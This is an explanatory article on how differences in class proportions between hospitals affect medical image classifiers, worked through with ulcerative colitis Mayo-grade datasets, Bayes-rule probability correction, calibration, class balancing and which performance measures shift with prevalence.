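# Differences in class proportions between hospitals and their effect on medical image classifiers

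## What it means for two hospitals to have different class proportions

A medical image classifier is a program that sorts images into classes, such as the presence or absence of a disease or the grades of its severity. It learns from images that doctors have already labelled, usually at one hospital or a few. The share of images in each class (the class proportions) varies between hospitals. When a classifier is trained at one hospital (the source hospital) and used at another (the target hospital), the new images will therefore often contain the same classes in different proportions. The classifier's predictions still reflect the source hospital's proportions, which can lead to wrong grades and misleading probabilities.

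Two collections of bowel images from patients with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the lining of the colon, show how much class proportions can differ between hospitals. Every image has a severity grade from 0 to 3. LIMUC, a public dataset, holds 11,276 images from Marmara University in Istanbul. The second collection holds 10,265 images. *Weakly-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Proportion-Constrained Pseudo-Labeling* (Okuo, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025) calls it only "Private", but *Deep Bayesian Active Learning-to-Rank with Relative Annotation* (Kadota, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the same counts and names the source as Kyoto Second Red Cross Hospital in Japan. Grade 0 makes up 54.14% of LIMUC and 65.06% of the Kyoto set. The shares are 27.07% and 19.44% for grade 1, and 11.12% and 13.59% for grade 2. Grade 3, the severe cases, makes up 7.67% of LIMUC and 1.92% of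 the Kyoto set, so severe images are about four times as common in LIMUC.

### Grades, images and predictions

The grades belong to the Mayo endoscopic score. Grade 0 means a normal lining or inactive disease. In grade 1, the lining is red, the pattern of blood vessels has faded a little and the tissue bleeds slightly on contact (mild friability). Grade 2 brings marked redness, erosions and the loss of the vessel pattern, and grade 3 brings spontaneous bleeding and ulcers. *Clinical statistical analysis plan for the ACCURE trial* lists this grade as one component of a larger Mayo score that also includes stool frequency and rectal bleeding. Doctors often group the four grades into remission (0 or 1) and active disease (2 or 3).

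One examination yields about 20 to 40 images from different places along the colon, according to Yamaguchi, Iwana and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Ulcerative Colitis Severity Estimation Using Patient-Level Diagnoses*, and the doctor's report records only the grade of the worst one. Routine records therefore give the proportions of patients by worst grade, which can be far from the proportions of images. Someone with a single ulcerated stretch in an otherwise quiet colon counts as one Mayo 3 patient, but might contribute two Mayo 3 images and twenty-five of Mayo 0. The figures for LIMUC and Kyoto count images, and somebody had to grade each image specially. At Marmara two gastroenterologists did so independently, a third graded the images on which they differed, and the majority decided, as the dataset's own page, *Labeled Images for Ulcerative Colitis (LIMUC) Dataset* (2022),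 explains. (That page prints 27.70% for Mayo 1, but its counts give 27.07%.)

A classifier for the Mayo scale takes one image and returns four numbers, one per grade, that add up to 1. *Class Distance Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss for Ulcerative Colitis Severity Estimation* (Polat, Ergenc and colleagues, 2022) gives sample outputs for an image whose true grade is 0, including (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.1, 0.3). The simplest rule for turning these numbers into a single grade picks the largest. It classifies both outputs as Mayo 0, although the second assigns a 30% probability to severe disease. Each number represents the probability of a grade given the image, which depends partly on how common that grade was in the training data.

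### Three ways in which hospitals can differ

Let x be an image and y its grade. Then p(y) is the share of each grade at a hospital, in other words the class proportions, and p(x | y) describes which images occur within a grade and how often. Label-proportion shift is the case where the shares change and the images within each grade do not:

p_source(y) ≠ p_target(y), while p_source(x | y) = p_target(x | y) for every grade y.

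Under pure label-proportion shift, if someone draws a Mayo 2 image at random from each hospital, nothing in the two images helps to tell which hospital each came from. The two archives as a whole still look different, because one has fewer images of bleeding ulcers. The survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) calls this label shift, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) calls it prevalence shift. It is also known as prior probability shift.

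In appearance shift, p(x | y) changes, so images of the same grade look different at the two hospitals. Different endoscopes are an obvious cause. Marmara's doctors used a Pentax processor and colonoscope, according to *Comparative Analysis of Deep Neural Networks for Automated Ulcerative Colitis Severity Assessment*, whereas a public colitis dataset from Wuhan in China consists of Olympus images, according to *A hybrid approach of vision transformers and CNNs* (Shah, Taj and colleagues, 2024). Appearance shift can also occur within one hospital. The Endo-UC dataset, described in *A comprehensive multimodal dataset and benchmark for ulcerative colitis scoring in endoscopy* (Ghatwary, Yue and colleagues, 2026), includes 516 high-resolution images taken directly from the endoscopy processor at an Egyptian centre and 782 from video recorded at the same centre, at lower resolution and with different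 lighting. Terms vary too. Castro and colleagues use "acquisition shift" for changes in equipment or protocol, while *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists differing devices as a common cause of "covariate shift", a general term for a change in the inputs.

Grading shift means that the two hospitals would give the same image different grades. In 2016, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance that removed mild friability from the definition of grade 1 on the Mayo score (Vuyyuru, Travis and colleagues (2026), *The UCEIS and UC-100 score were responsive endoscopic and global indices*). An image with slight contact bleeding and no worse sign is a 1 under the older definition, but a grader using the newer one will probably give it a 2. Graders can also disagree when the definition stays the same. Two readers in a University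 of Michigan study agreed on only 72.1% of images (Stidham, Liu and colleagues (2019), *Performance of a Deep Learning Model vs Human Reviewers*).

Real hospitals differ in all of these ways at once. In *Automated AI-based Mayo Endoscopic Scoring for ulcerative colitis*, Hammouda, Dakarapu and colleagues (2026) compared LIMUC with the Wuhan images and with images of children treated in Atlanta. The grade distributions "differed substantially", and so did the labelling. Marmara used majority voting, Wuhan's experts discussed disagreements to consensus, and in Atlanta the treating doctor assigned the labels. Grading shift can also be mistaken for label-proportion shift. Kyoto has more Mayo 2 and much less Mayo 3 than Istanbul, which is what a milder group of patients would produce, but graders who were stricter about assigning Mayo 3 would change the counts in the same direction.

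### Why the definition suits diseases that cause the image

Splitting the data distribution into p(y) and p(x | y) helps only if p(x | y) can stay fixed while p(y) changes. Castro and colleagues connect this condition to the direction of cause and effect. In a task they call anticausal, the disease causes the appearance, and the classifier infers the disease from it. For example, inflammation wipes out the visible vessel pattern, and the camera records the result. Severe inflammation looks the same whether a hospital receives ten such patients a month or a hundred. When the label instead follows from the image, it is more natural to treat p(y | x), the rule that leads from image to label, as fixed.

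Castro and colleagues distinguish cases where the disease causes the image from cases where the image causes the label by asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. It could not change a melanoma diagnosis made from a biopsy, so the disease counts as the cause. It could change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", which is based on the picture. The Mayo grade is an awkward case because gastroenterologists read it off the image. The definition can still apply because inflammation causes both the image's appearance and the grade, and Castro and colleagues note that researchers often treat a common cause much like the anticausal case. That seems reasonable as long as graders at both hospitals judge the inflammation accurately and in the same way.

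Even then, label-proportion shift is only an approximation for colitis. Severity is continuous, as Kadota and colleagues stress, and experts often see images that belong near 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. If Kyoto's patients are milder overall, its Mayo 2 images are probably closer to the bottom of the grade than Istanbul's, so p(x | y) changes somewhat even with identical endoscopes and graders. The approximation should hold better where a laboratory result supplies the label.

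### Why proportions differ

A hospital's class proportions depend largely on which patients have endoscopies and why. A referral centre receives patients whose disease smaller hospitals could not control, so it tends to see more of grades 2 and 3. Screening programmes invite people with no known disease and find mostly healthy bowels. Surveillance brings back people with long-standing colitis, whose risk of colorectal cancer Ghatwary and colleagues put at two to four times the usual. Many of them will be in remission when examined, whereas an examination during a flare is likely to find inflammation.

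Clinical trials select patients even more narrowly. Vuyyuru and colleagues reanalysed a trial of mirikizumab, an antibody drug for colitis, in which every patient they analysed started at Mayo 2 or 3. An archive of the entry examinations would contain no patient with a worst grade of 0 or 1. Treatment also changes the mix. The trial's definition of success included a grade of 0 or 1 at week 12, so patients for whom the drug works move down the scale within three months. A hospital whose patients get effective drugs early should therefore accumulate more Mayo 0 images than one whose patients wait.

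The incidence of colitis varies by region. Hammouda and colleagues cite about 32.5 new cases per 100,000 people in the United States, with historically lower but rising rates in parts of Asia and South America. Incidence mainly determines how many colitis patients a hospital has compared with healthy people. It affects the mix of grades among those patients only indirectly, for example if many of them are newly diagnosed and still untreated. Season is a bigger concern for chest X-rays, because pneumonia is more common in winter.

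Class proportions also depend on which images staff keep. Marmara collected 19,537 images and kept 11,276, after staff removed those with debris, poor bowel preparation or bad image quality. The Wuhan team cut 12,163 to 7,978 for similar reasons. This changes the proportions if bad images are more common in one grade than another, which may well be the case when the bowel is bleeding. The number of images kept per patient also matters. Active disease accounts for 46% of the Atlanta images (52 of 113), 40% of Wuhan's (3,182 of 7,978) and 19% of LIMUC's. But the Atlanta set has only one or two images from each of 80 children, while LIMUC averages 20 per patient, so part of the gap between them may come from what each hospital kept.

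Finally, dataset builders change proportions on purpose, because a classifier learns little about a grade with few training images. Dağcı, Yağlı and colleagues at Istanbul University assembled 4,000 images, with roughly 1,000 in each Mayo grade, for *Deep Learning Model for Mayo Score Classification from Colonoscopy Images*. Endo-UC includes 131 Mayo 0 images that an earlier team had brought in to reduce imbalance. Researchers studying Barrett's oesophagus, a precancerous condition of the gullet, enrich their datasets with rare cancers for the same reason. Castro and colleagues warn that rebalancing the classes during training also changes the proportions, so the classifier learns from proportions that no hospital has.

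### Measuring the difference

Total variation distance puts a number on the gap between two hospitals. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class proportions:

TV = ½ Σ |p_source(y) − p_target(y)|, summed over all grades y.

The proportions of the four grades differ between Istanbul and Kyoto by 10.92, 7.63, 2.47 and 5.75 percentage points. These differences add up to 26.77, and half of that is about 13.4 points, or 0.134 on a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no class in common). This means at least 13.4% of the images in one collection would have to change grade for its proportions to match the other's.

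The imbalance ratio describes one hospital at a time. It is the share of the largest class divided by the share of the smallest, about 7 for LIMUC and 34 for Kyoto. When the ratio is high, the rarest class has few examples for training or testing. The table also includes three other colitis datasets: Stidham and colleagues' University of Michigan images, the balanced Istanbul University set, and Endo-UC.

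| Dataset | Mayo 0 | Mayo 1 | Mayo 2 | Mayo 3 | Imbalance ratio | TV distance from LIMUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMUC (Marmara University, Istanbul) | 54.1% | 27.1% | 11.1% | 7.7% | 7.1 | 0 |
| Kyoto Second Red Cross Hospital | 65.1% | 19.4% | 13.6% | 1.9% | 33.9 | 0.134 |
| University of Michigan | 54.2% | 21.7% | 13.8% | 10.3% | 5.3 | 0.054 |
| Istanbul University (balanced) | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% | about 1 | about 0.31 |
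| Endo-UC | 11.8% | 21.0% | 36.4% | 30.8% | 3.1 | 0.484 |

Datasets from nearby places don't necessarily have similar class proportions. Michigan's proportions are the closest to LIMUC's, while those of a dataset from LIMUC's own city differ from LIMUC's more than twice as much as Kyoto's do, because its makers balanced the classes. The imbalance ratio also doesn't show which class is rare. Endo-UC has a lower ratio than LIMUC, but its smallest class is Mayo 0, which is LIMUC's largest.

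Total variation distance can also understate large relative differences in rare classes, because it adds up differences in percentage points. Mayo 0 contributes almost twice as much to the Istanbul–Kyoto distance as Mayo 3 does, although the share of Mayo 0 differs by a factor of only 1.2 and that of Mayo 3 by a factor of four. The distance also depends on how the classes are defined. If the grades are merged into remission and active disease, the active share is 18.8% in Istanbul and 15.5% in Kyoto, and the distance drops to 0.033. Merging hides most of the mismatch, since severe images make up 41% of the active ones in Istanbul and 12% in Kyoto.

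The Kyoto figure for severe disease is also less certain than its two decimal places make it look. It is based on 197 severe images in a collection from 388 patients, and images from the same patient tend to be similar. Ten more patients with twenty severe images each would roughly double the count.

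## How the training hospital's proportions enter each prediction

A classifier's outputs depend on both what each Mayo grade looks like and how common that grade was at the training hospital. Bayes' rule describes how these two factors combine, so it can also be used to replace the training hospital's proportions with another hospital's.

### From likelihood to probability

Among all source-hospital images that look like a given image x, the share with grade y is

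p_source(y | x) = p(x | y) × p_source(y) / Σ [p(x | k) × p_source(k)], summed over all grades k.

The likelihood p(x | y) measures how common images like x are within grade y. Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the grade's share at the training hospital, then divides by a total that makes the probabilities across grades add up to 1. If two grades fit an image equally well, the rarer one gets a lower probability, sometimes much lower.

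A neural network learns to estimate p_source(y | x) directly, without calculating these terms separately. During training, a loss function penalises it for giving the correct grade a low probability. The average penalty is smallest when the output for each image matches the mix of grades among training images that look like it. That mix is p_source(y | x), which depends on the source proportions, so a well-trained network's outputs depend on them too. The same is true of logistic regression and any other model whose outputs estimate these probabilities, as Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) note in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*.

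They also derive an exact correction for label-proportion shift. Rearranging Bayes' rule at the source hospital gives

p(x | y) = p_source(y | x) × p_source(x) / p_source(y).

The target hospital has an equation of the same form, with its own proportions. Since the likelihood on the left is the same at both hospitals, the two right-hand sides must be equal, which leads to

p_target(y | x) = [p_source(x) / p_target(x)] × [p_target(y) / p_source(y)] × p_source(y | x).

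The first bracket has the same value for every grade, so it drops out once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The second bracket is the proportion ratio r(y), a grade's share at the target hospital divided by its share in the training data. This leaves

p_target(y | x) = r(y) × p_source(y | x) / Σ [r(k) × p_source(k | x)].

The correction multiplies each output by the ratio of that grade's proportion at the target hospital to its proportion in the training data, then rescales the results. It doesn't require knowing the likelihoods or changing the network. But every grade found at the target hospital must also occur in the training data, a condition that Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) state in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Without Mayo 0 images in the training data, the ratio for Mayo 0 would have zero in the denominator.

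### The same image in Istanbul and Kyoto

Suppose a classifier trained on LIMUC returns probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.45 for Mayo grades 0 to 3, so grade 3 is the most probable. The table shows these probabilities corrected for the class proportions in the Kyoto collection, using the image counts that Kadota and colleagues give for both collections.

| Grade | Output with LIMUC proportions | Proportion ratio, Kyoto to LIMUC | Product | Corrected for Kyoto |
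|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo 0 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.060 | 0.08 |
| Mayo 1 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.108 | 0.15 |
| Mayo 2 | 0.35 | 1.22 | 0.428 | 0.60 |
| Mayo 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.113 | 0.16 |

The best answer for the same image is Mayo 3 in Istanbul but Mayo 2 in Kyoto. Dividing the outputs by the LIMUC proportions shows that such an image is about 1.9 times as likely to occur within Mayo 3 as within Mayo 2, so its appearance favours severe disease. This is enough to make Mayo 3 the best answer in Istanbul, where Mayo 2 is only 1.45 times as common as Mayo 3, but not in Kyoto, where Mayo 2 is 7.1 times as common.

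Kyoto's share of severe images is uncertain, but the predicted class here doesn't depend on its exact value. If Kyoto had twice as many severe images, the corrected probability of Mayo 3 would be 0.28 instead of 0.16, and Mayo 2 would still be the most probable class at 0.52.

When a disease is more common at the target hospital than in the training data, the classifier underestimates how common it is. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. One week in January, it flags 5% of X-rays. They argue that the true share is probably even higher, because the classifier's predictions on ambiguous X-rays still reflect the low rate in the training data.

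The correction is exact only if the classifier is calibrated at the source hospital, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines this for all classes together. Among source images that receive the same set of outputs, the actual share of each class must equal the probability predicted for it. A rather crude classifier that ignores some of what is visible in the image can still meet this condition.

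Neural networks often fail this test unless their outputs are adjusted after training, and the error then carries over when the outputs are corrected for another hospital's proportions. Suppose a network gives 0.90 for Mayo 3 and 0.10 for Mayo 2, but only 70% of such images at Marmara are Mayo 3. For Kyoto, the formula turns 0.90 into 0.65, so the prediction stays Mayo 3. Starting from the correct 0.70, the formula would have given 0.32, and Mayo 2 would have been the better choice.

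### What balanced training changes

Developers balance the classes in training by repeating images of rare classes (oversampling), dropping images of common ones (undersampling), or giving rare classes more weight in the loss function. *Ulcerative Colitis Mayo Endoscopic Scoring Classification with Active Learning* (2023), for example, uses balanced subsets of the LIMUC dataset with 50 to 500 images per grade. The predictions of a classifier trained on such a subset reflect a proportion of 25% for each of the four grades.

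With a balanced training set, the denominators of the proportion ratios are all 0.25. For Kyoto, the ratios become 2.60, 0.78, 0.54 and 0.08, and the four outputs from the example become about 0.28, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.07. Mayo 2 is still the most probable grade, but it is much less certain, and a completely healthy bowel is four times as probable as severe disease. The same outputs lead to different probabilities here because a balanced classifier reaches 0.45 for Mayo 3 on weaker visual evidence. For the image in the table, it would have returned about 0.01, 0.06, 0.33 and 0.61. Correcting those outputs with the balanced ratios gives the table's Kyoto probabilities again.

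Models trained on patient records show the same effect, at nearly the size Bayes' rule predicts. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, using both the original class proportions and equal ones. In one dataset of 4,407 people with chest pain, 11.1% had obstructive coronary artery disease. Raising that share to 50% in the training data multiplies the odds of disease by eight, so each patient's predicted odds should be eight times too high, which makes the log odds 2.08 too high. The calibration intercept measures roughly this error, with negative values for overestimated risk. It was 0.05 for a logistic regression trained on the original data, −2.08 after oversampling and −2.12 after undersampling.

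Across all ten datasets, balancing left the models' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones about the same or slightly worse. It also raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080 (lower is better). These results show how balancing affects predicted probabilities, but because the datasets contain laboratory values and similar records, they provide little evidence on whether balancing helps an image network learn to recognize a rare grade.

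One also cannot always assume that balancing builds in exactly equal proportions. For a model of deaths in intensive care within 48 hours, where 4.6% of cases were deaths, equal proportions would give an intercept of about −3.0. Undersampling gave −3.16, but oversampling gave only −0.91. A likely reason is that this more flexible model partly memorised the repeated cases, which a large image network could also do.

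SMOTE creates new rare-class cases by interpolating between real ones. According to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), the proportion-ratio correction repairs probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because the synthetic cases change p(x | y) as well as the class proportions. Artificial endoscopy images might do the same if they look less varied than real ones. Developers seldom check the resulting probabilities; *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies of such methods and found none that reported a measure of calibration.

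Some newer models get no training images for the task and rely on their general training, so nobody can count the class proportions built into their predictions. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) approximates these proportions by averaging a model's predictions over a set of development examples.

### Which scores move with the proportions

A two-class example shows which performance measures depend on class proportions. A classifier gives each image a disease probability of either 0.80 or 0.05 and flags those with 0.80. The source and target hospitals each have 1,000 images and differ only in the share that are diseased, which is 20% at the source and 4% at the target.

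| Measure | Source hospital | Target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased images flagged | 160 of 200 | 32 of 40 |
| Healthy images flagged | 40 of 800 | 48 of 960 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 94.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 40% |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Diseased images expected from the probabilities | 200 | 110 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of diseased images that the classifier flags. It stays the same because the disease affects the classifier's output only through the image, and diseased images look alike at both hospitals. Lipton and colleagues prove this for any fixed classifier and any number of classes. Specificity, the share of healthy images left unflagged, stays at 95% for the same reason. AUROC is the probability that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one, counting ties as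 half. It compares one image from each class, so class proportions don't affect it.

The other measures depend on both classes. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged images that show the disease. It halves at the target hospital because there are fewer diseased images to flag and more healthy ones to flag by mistake. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls with it. The predicted probabilities are also miscalibrated, since they add up to 110 diseased images and the target hospital has 40. Multiplying each class's probability by its proportion ratio (0.2 for disease, 1.2 for health), then rescaling the two results to sum to 1, changes a disease probability of 0.80 to 0.40 and one of 0.05 to 0.009, which are the true frequencies there.

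People say that a classifier "degrades" at a new hospital both when its measured performance drops and when its decisions are worse than they could be with the right proportions. In the example, each happens without the other. F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.53, yet no other way of flagging images by the classifier's two scores would give a higher F1 at the target hospital. The task has become harder by that measure, and correcting the probabilities can't restore the old F1. Accuracy rises to 94.4%, but calling every image healthy would be right 96% of the time, because even the flagged images are more likely healthy than diseased after correction.

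That rule would also miss every sick patient. The correction gives the right probabilities, but the best decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the Mayo example, 100 Kyoto images with those outputs would include about 60 of grade 2 and 16 of grade 3. Answering Mayo 2 instead of Mayo 3 would get 44 more of them right but would undergrade the 16 severe ones.

Aihara, de Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, trained a network to find an unusual course of an artery behind the knee, which surgeons risk cutting. They deliberately enriched the training and internal test data with cases of the variant, so 36.5% of the patients in the internal test had it, against 6.0% at a public hospital in São Paulo. From the internal test to the São Paulo hospital, recall barely changed, from 0.975 to 0.972, and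 AUROC went from 0.982 to 0.971, but positive predictive value dropped from 0.981 to 0.660 and F1 from 0.978 to 0.786.

The paper attributes the drop in precision to the difference in prevalence, but prevalence explains less than half of it. With the recall and specificity of the internal test, precision at a prevalence of 6.0% would be about 0.85. Specificity also fell from 0.989 to 0.969, which roughly tripled the false alarms, to 18 against 35 correct detections. Some other difference between the hospitals may have caused this fall, or it may be partly due to chance.

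Positive predictive value drops more sharply when the disease is even rarer. *Cardiac amyloidosis detection from a single echocardiographic video clip* describes a network that detects protein deposits in the heart muscle on ultrasound. Sensitivity was 91.2% in the training data and 89.0% in a dataset where 1% of patients had the disease, and specificity was 96.2% in both. Positive predictive value fell from 96.8% in the training data to 24.0% in the other dataset. The cut-offs also differed (0.5 and, after recalibration, 0.06), so prevalence wasn't the only thing that changed, but with so many healthy patients, even a 4% false-alarm rate produces more false positives than true ones. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports the same division between measures that stay stable and measures that change with prevalence across 30 imaging tasks.

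### Clear images and ambiguous ones

A change in proportions matters little for an image that clearly fits one grade. If the LIMUC classifier gives 0.98 to Mayo 3 and 0.02 to Mayo 2, the Kyoto correction lowers the 0.98 to 0.91, and Mayo 3 is still the best answer. For images between these two grades, Mayo 3 remains the best answer in Kyoto only if the classifier gave it at least 0.83. Images scored between 0.50 and 0.83 for Mayo 3 switch to Mayo 2. The number of changed grades depends on how many images fall in that range, and there will be many because the four grades divide a continuous scale.

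Rare grades suffer most because their proportion ratios can be extreme, like the 0.25 for Mayo 3 in Kyoto.

Saerens and colleagues trained small networks on tables of medical measurements, not images, using 50 cases of each class, and tested them on data where one class made up 20% of cases. Correcting the predictions with the true test proportions raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% on diabetes data and from 68.0% to 79.1% on liver disorders. On breast cancer data, which the networks already classified well, accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.6%. The researchers also used artificial data to vary the mismatch between training and test proportions. After balanced training, the correction added 3.9 percentage points when the first class made up 10% of the test cases, but only 0.2 when it made up 40%.

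### A test on pathology images

Results for images can be less encouraging. In *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification*, Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues (2025) studied tissue from 303 patients with colorectal cancer. Annotators marked every identifiable cell, 185,432 in all, so the team knew the natural proportions. The team then built seven training sets that were more or less balanced, with limits of 256 to 16,384 cells per type, and trained networks to distinguish 16 types. A type's share in training differed from its natural share by a factor of 1.1 to 20. The proportion-ratio correction helped in 24 of 109 cases, which were apparently combinations of a cell type and a training set. In the other 85, it made no improvement or made results worse.

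Tachibana and colleagues conclude that how well the network separates the cell types has 412 times the influence of the mismatch in proportions. They got this figure by dividing one regression coefficient, 1.650, by another, 0.004, but the two variables are on different scales. The separation score mostly lies between 0.3 and 0.6, while the mismatch can exceed 20. A fairer comparison is how much the F1 score changes over each variable's whole range, which is 0.695 for separation and 0.134 for mismatch, a ratio of about five to one.

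Separation clearly predicts which cell types the network classifies well, but it is much less clear whether it predicts where the correction helps. The average separation score was 0.353 in the cases that improved and 0.396 in the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.102). Unexpectedly, the correction helped more often where the mismatch was smaller. The mismatch averaged a factor of 2.3 in the cases that improved and 5.5 in the rest, a statistically significant difference.

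This conflicts with the simple theory, under which a larger mismatch leaves more to gain, but the experiment did not meet the theory's assumptions. When choosing training cells, the team prioritized those that automated methods had misclassified and experts had then corrected. Difficult cells were therefore probably over-represented, especially in the smaller training sets, so p(x | y) in training differed from p(x | y) in the tissue. Saerens and colleagues require that training cases be chosen by class alone. The network also reached 77% accuracy on its training data but only 69% on validation data, a gap that often accompanies overconfident probabilities.

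The choice of score may also matter, because the study uses each cell type's F1 score, whereas the correction is designed to maximize the total number of correct answers, which can lower recall on rare types. The 24 out of 109 are therefore a good reason for caution in applying the formula to whatever a network returns, but weak evidence that proportions don't matter. The paper proposes skipping the correction when the separation score is above 0.294, but this score had an AUROC of only 0.61 for telling the two groups of cases apart, and the cut-off comes from a single dataset of stained cells.

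## Telling a change in proportions from other differences between hospitals

Different class proportions are only one possible reason a classifier does badly at a new hospital. They can't change accuracy by more than a fixed amount, so arithmetic on the class counts often shows whether something else must be wrong.

### How far proportions alone can move accuracy

A classifier's accuracy at a hospital is the average of its recalls, weighted by the class proportions there. Under pure label-proportion shift, each class has the same recall at both hospitals, so the change in accuracy is

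accuracy_target − accuracy_source = Σ [p_target(y) − p_source(y)] × recall(y), summed over all classes y.

The classes that become more common gain a combined share equal to the total variation distance, and the other classes lose the same amount. Accuracy can change by at most this distance, which happens when the classifier gets every case right in one of these groups and every case wrong in the other. Macro recall, the unweighted average of the recalls for each class, doesn't change. Both results hold whatever proportions the training data had, because the same trained classifier is used at both hospitals.

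The limit for Istanbul and Kyoto is 0.134, but a realistic change is much smaller. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Neural Networks for Automated Ulcerative Colitis Severity Assessment* reports recalls of 0.895, 0.656, 0.633 and 0.732 for Mayo 0 to 3, using ResNet18, a fairly small image network, trained and tested on LIMUC. These recalls give an accuracy of 0.79 when weighted by LIMUC's proportions and 0.81 when weighted by Kyoto's. The network should do slightly better in Kyoto because Mayo 0, the grade it recognizes best, is more common there.

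Other tests on LIMUC give similar figures. Polat and colleagues kept each patient's images together when they split the data, and three networks with an ordinary loss function reached accuracies of about 0.76. Hammouda and colleagues also split by patient and report 0.78. But when Okuo and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on LIMUC and tested it in Kyoto, its accuracy was 0.267. This drop of about 0.5 from the LIMUC results is nearly four times the limit. Its macro recall was 0.382, compared with 0.73 for the ResNet18 tested on LIMUC.

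The comparison isn't exact, because Okuo and colleagues report no LIMUC score for their network and trained it with different settings. But proportions alone could explain 0.267 only if the network's accuracy on LIMUC were 0.40 or less, which is worse than the 0.54 it would get by calling every LIMUC image Mayo 0. Other differences between the hospitals must account for most of the failure, and probably nearly all of it.

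The same arithmetic can show that a study wrongly blamed a difference in proportions. In *Opportunistic Osteoporosis Screening from Routine Knee Radiographs Using a Multi-Stage CNN Framework*, Sinnathakorn, Fahpinyo and colleagues (2026) sorted knee X-rays from a Thai hospital into normal bone, osteopenia (mild bone loss) and osteoporosis. On 150 X-rays from elsewhere, the probabilities for osteopenia collapsed, which the team attributes partly to "class-prior mismatch". But the classes were equal in size in both the balanced training set and the outside set, which had 50 X-rays per class. Even the Thai hospital's original images were only 0.054 away from equal proportions. Giving osteopenia more weight still raised its recall considerably, so the success of such a correction doesn't show that a difference in proportions was the cause.

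### Merged grades

Recall for a class that contains several grades can change with the proportions of those grades. Suppose a detector of active colitis recognizes 70% of Mayo 2 images and 95% of Mayo 3 images at every hospital. Mayo 2 images make up about 59% of the active images in LIMUC, the Istanbul dataset, and 88% in Kyoto, with Mayo 3 making up the rest. The detector's recall for active colitis is then 80% in Istanbul and 73% in Kyoto, even though images of each grade look exactly the same at both.

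The distribution p(x | active) is a mixture of p(x | Mayo 2) and p(x | Mayo 3), so it changes when the weights of the mixture change. A pure label-proportion shift across the four grades is then no longer one across the two merged classes. AUROC can change for the same reason. The limit on accuracy also has to be calculated from the four grades (0.134), not the merged classes (0.033).

Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. One reason is that patients there are often less severely ill. Sensitivity also depends on patients' other conditions, according to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study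 of how well tissue examination detects the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in two settings. Specificity depends on which other conditions the patients without the disease have.

Not every spectrum effect changes what a test result means. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) calls a spectrum effect a bias only if it changes the likelihood ratios as well as sensitivity or specificity. A likelihood ratio compares how common a result is among people with the disease and people without it. In cervical smear data from 1,781 women, several factors affected sensitivity or specificity, but not all of them changed these ratios. The colitis detector would meet the definition of bias. If it wrongly flags 5% of remission images at both hospitals, a positive result is 16 times as common in active disease as in remission in Istanbul,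 and 14.6 times in Kyoto. A negative result is also less reassuring in Kyoto, where its likelihood ratio is 0.28, compared with 0.21 in Istanbul.

Hammouda and colleagues trained a detector of active disease on LIMUC and tested it on images from Wuhan, where active images are more than twice as common. Sensitivity rose from 0.82 to 0.92, specificity fell from 0.98 to 0.85, and accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.88. A change in the proportions of the two classes alone could shift accuracy by up to 0.22, but it wouldn't change sensitivity or specificity. A change in accuracy below that limit therefore isn't proof that only proportions differ. A different mix of grades within each class may explain part of these changes, but the images and the labelling differed too.

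### Different graders

Doctors disagree about Mayo grades often enough that hospitals could differ substantially in how they grade the same images. Studies usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when doctors agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Quadratic weighted kappa counts a two-grade disagreement four times as heavily as a one-grade disagreement.

*Comparative Analysis* reports a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.781 between Marmara's two readers. Hammouda and colleagues' two experts reached 0.88 on the 113 images of children from Atlanta. Agreement was lower among the 13 expert endoscopists in *Inter-Observer Agreement of a New Endoscopic Score for Ulcerative Colitis Activity*, who scored videos of 16 patients. Their weighted kappa for the Mayo grade was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.66).

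*Comparative Analysis* also reports that 7,652 Marmara images had inconsistent labels. That would be two thirds of the 11,477 gradable images, which is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.781. The figure probably includes disagreements about whether an image was gradable.

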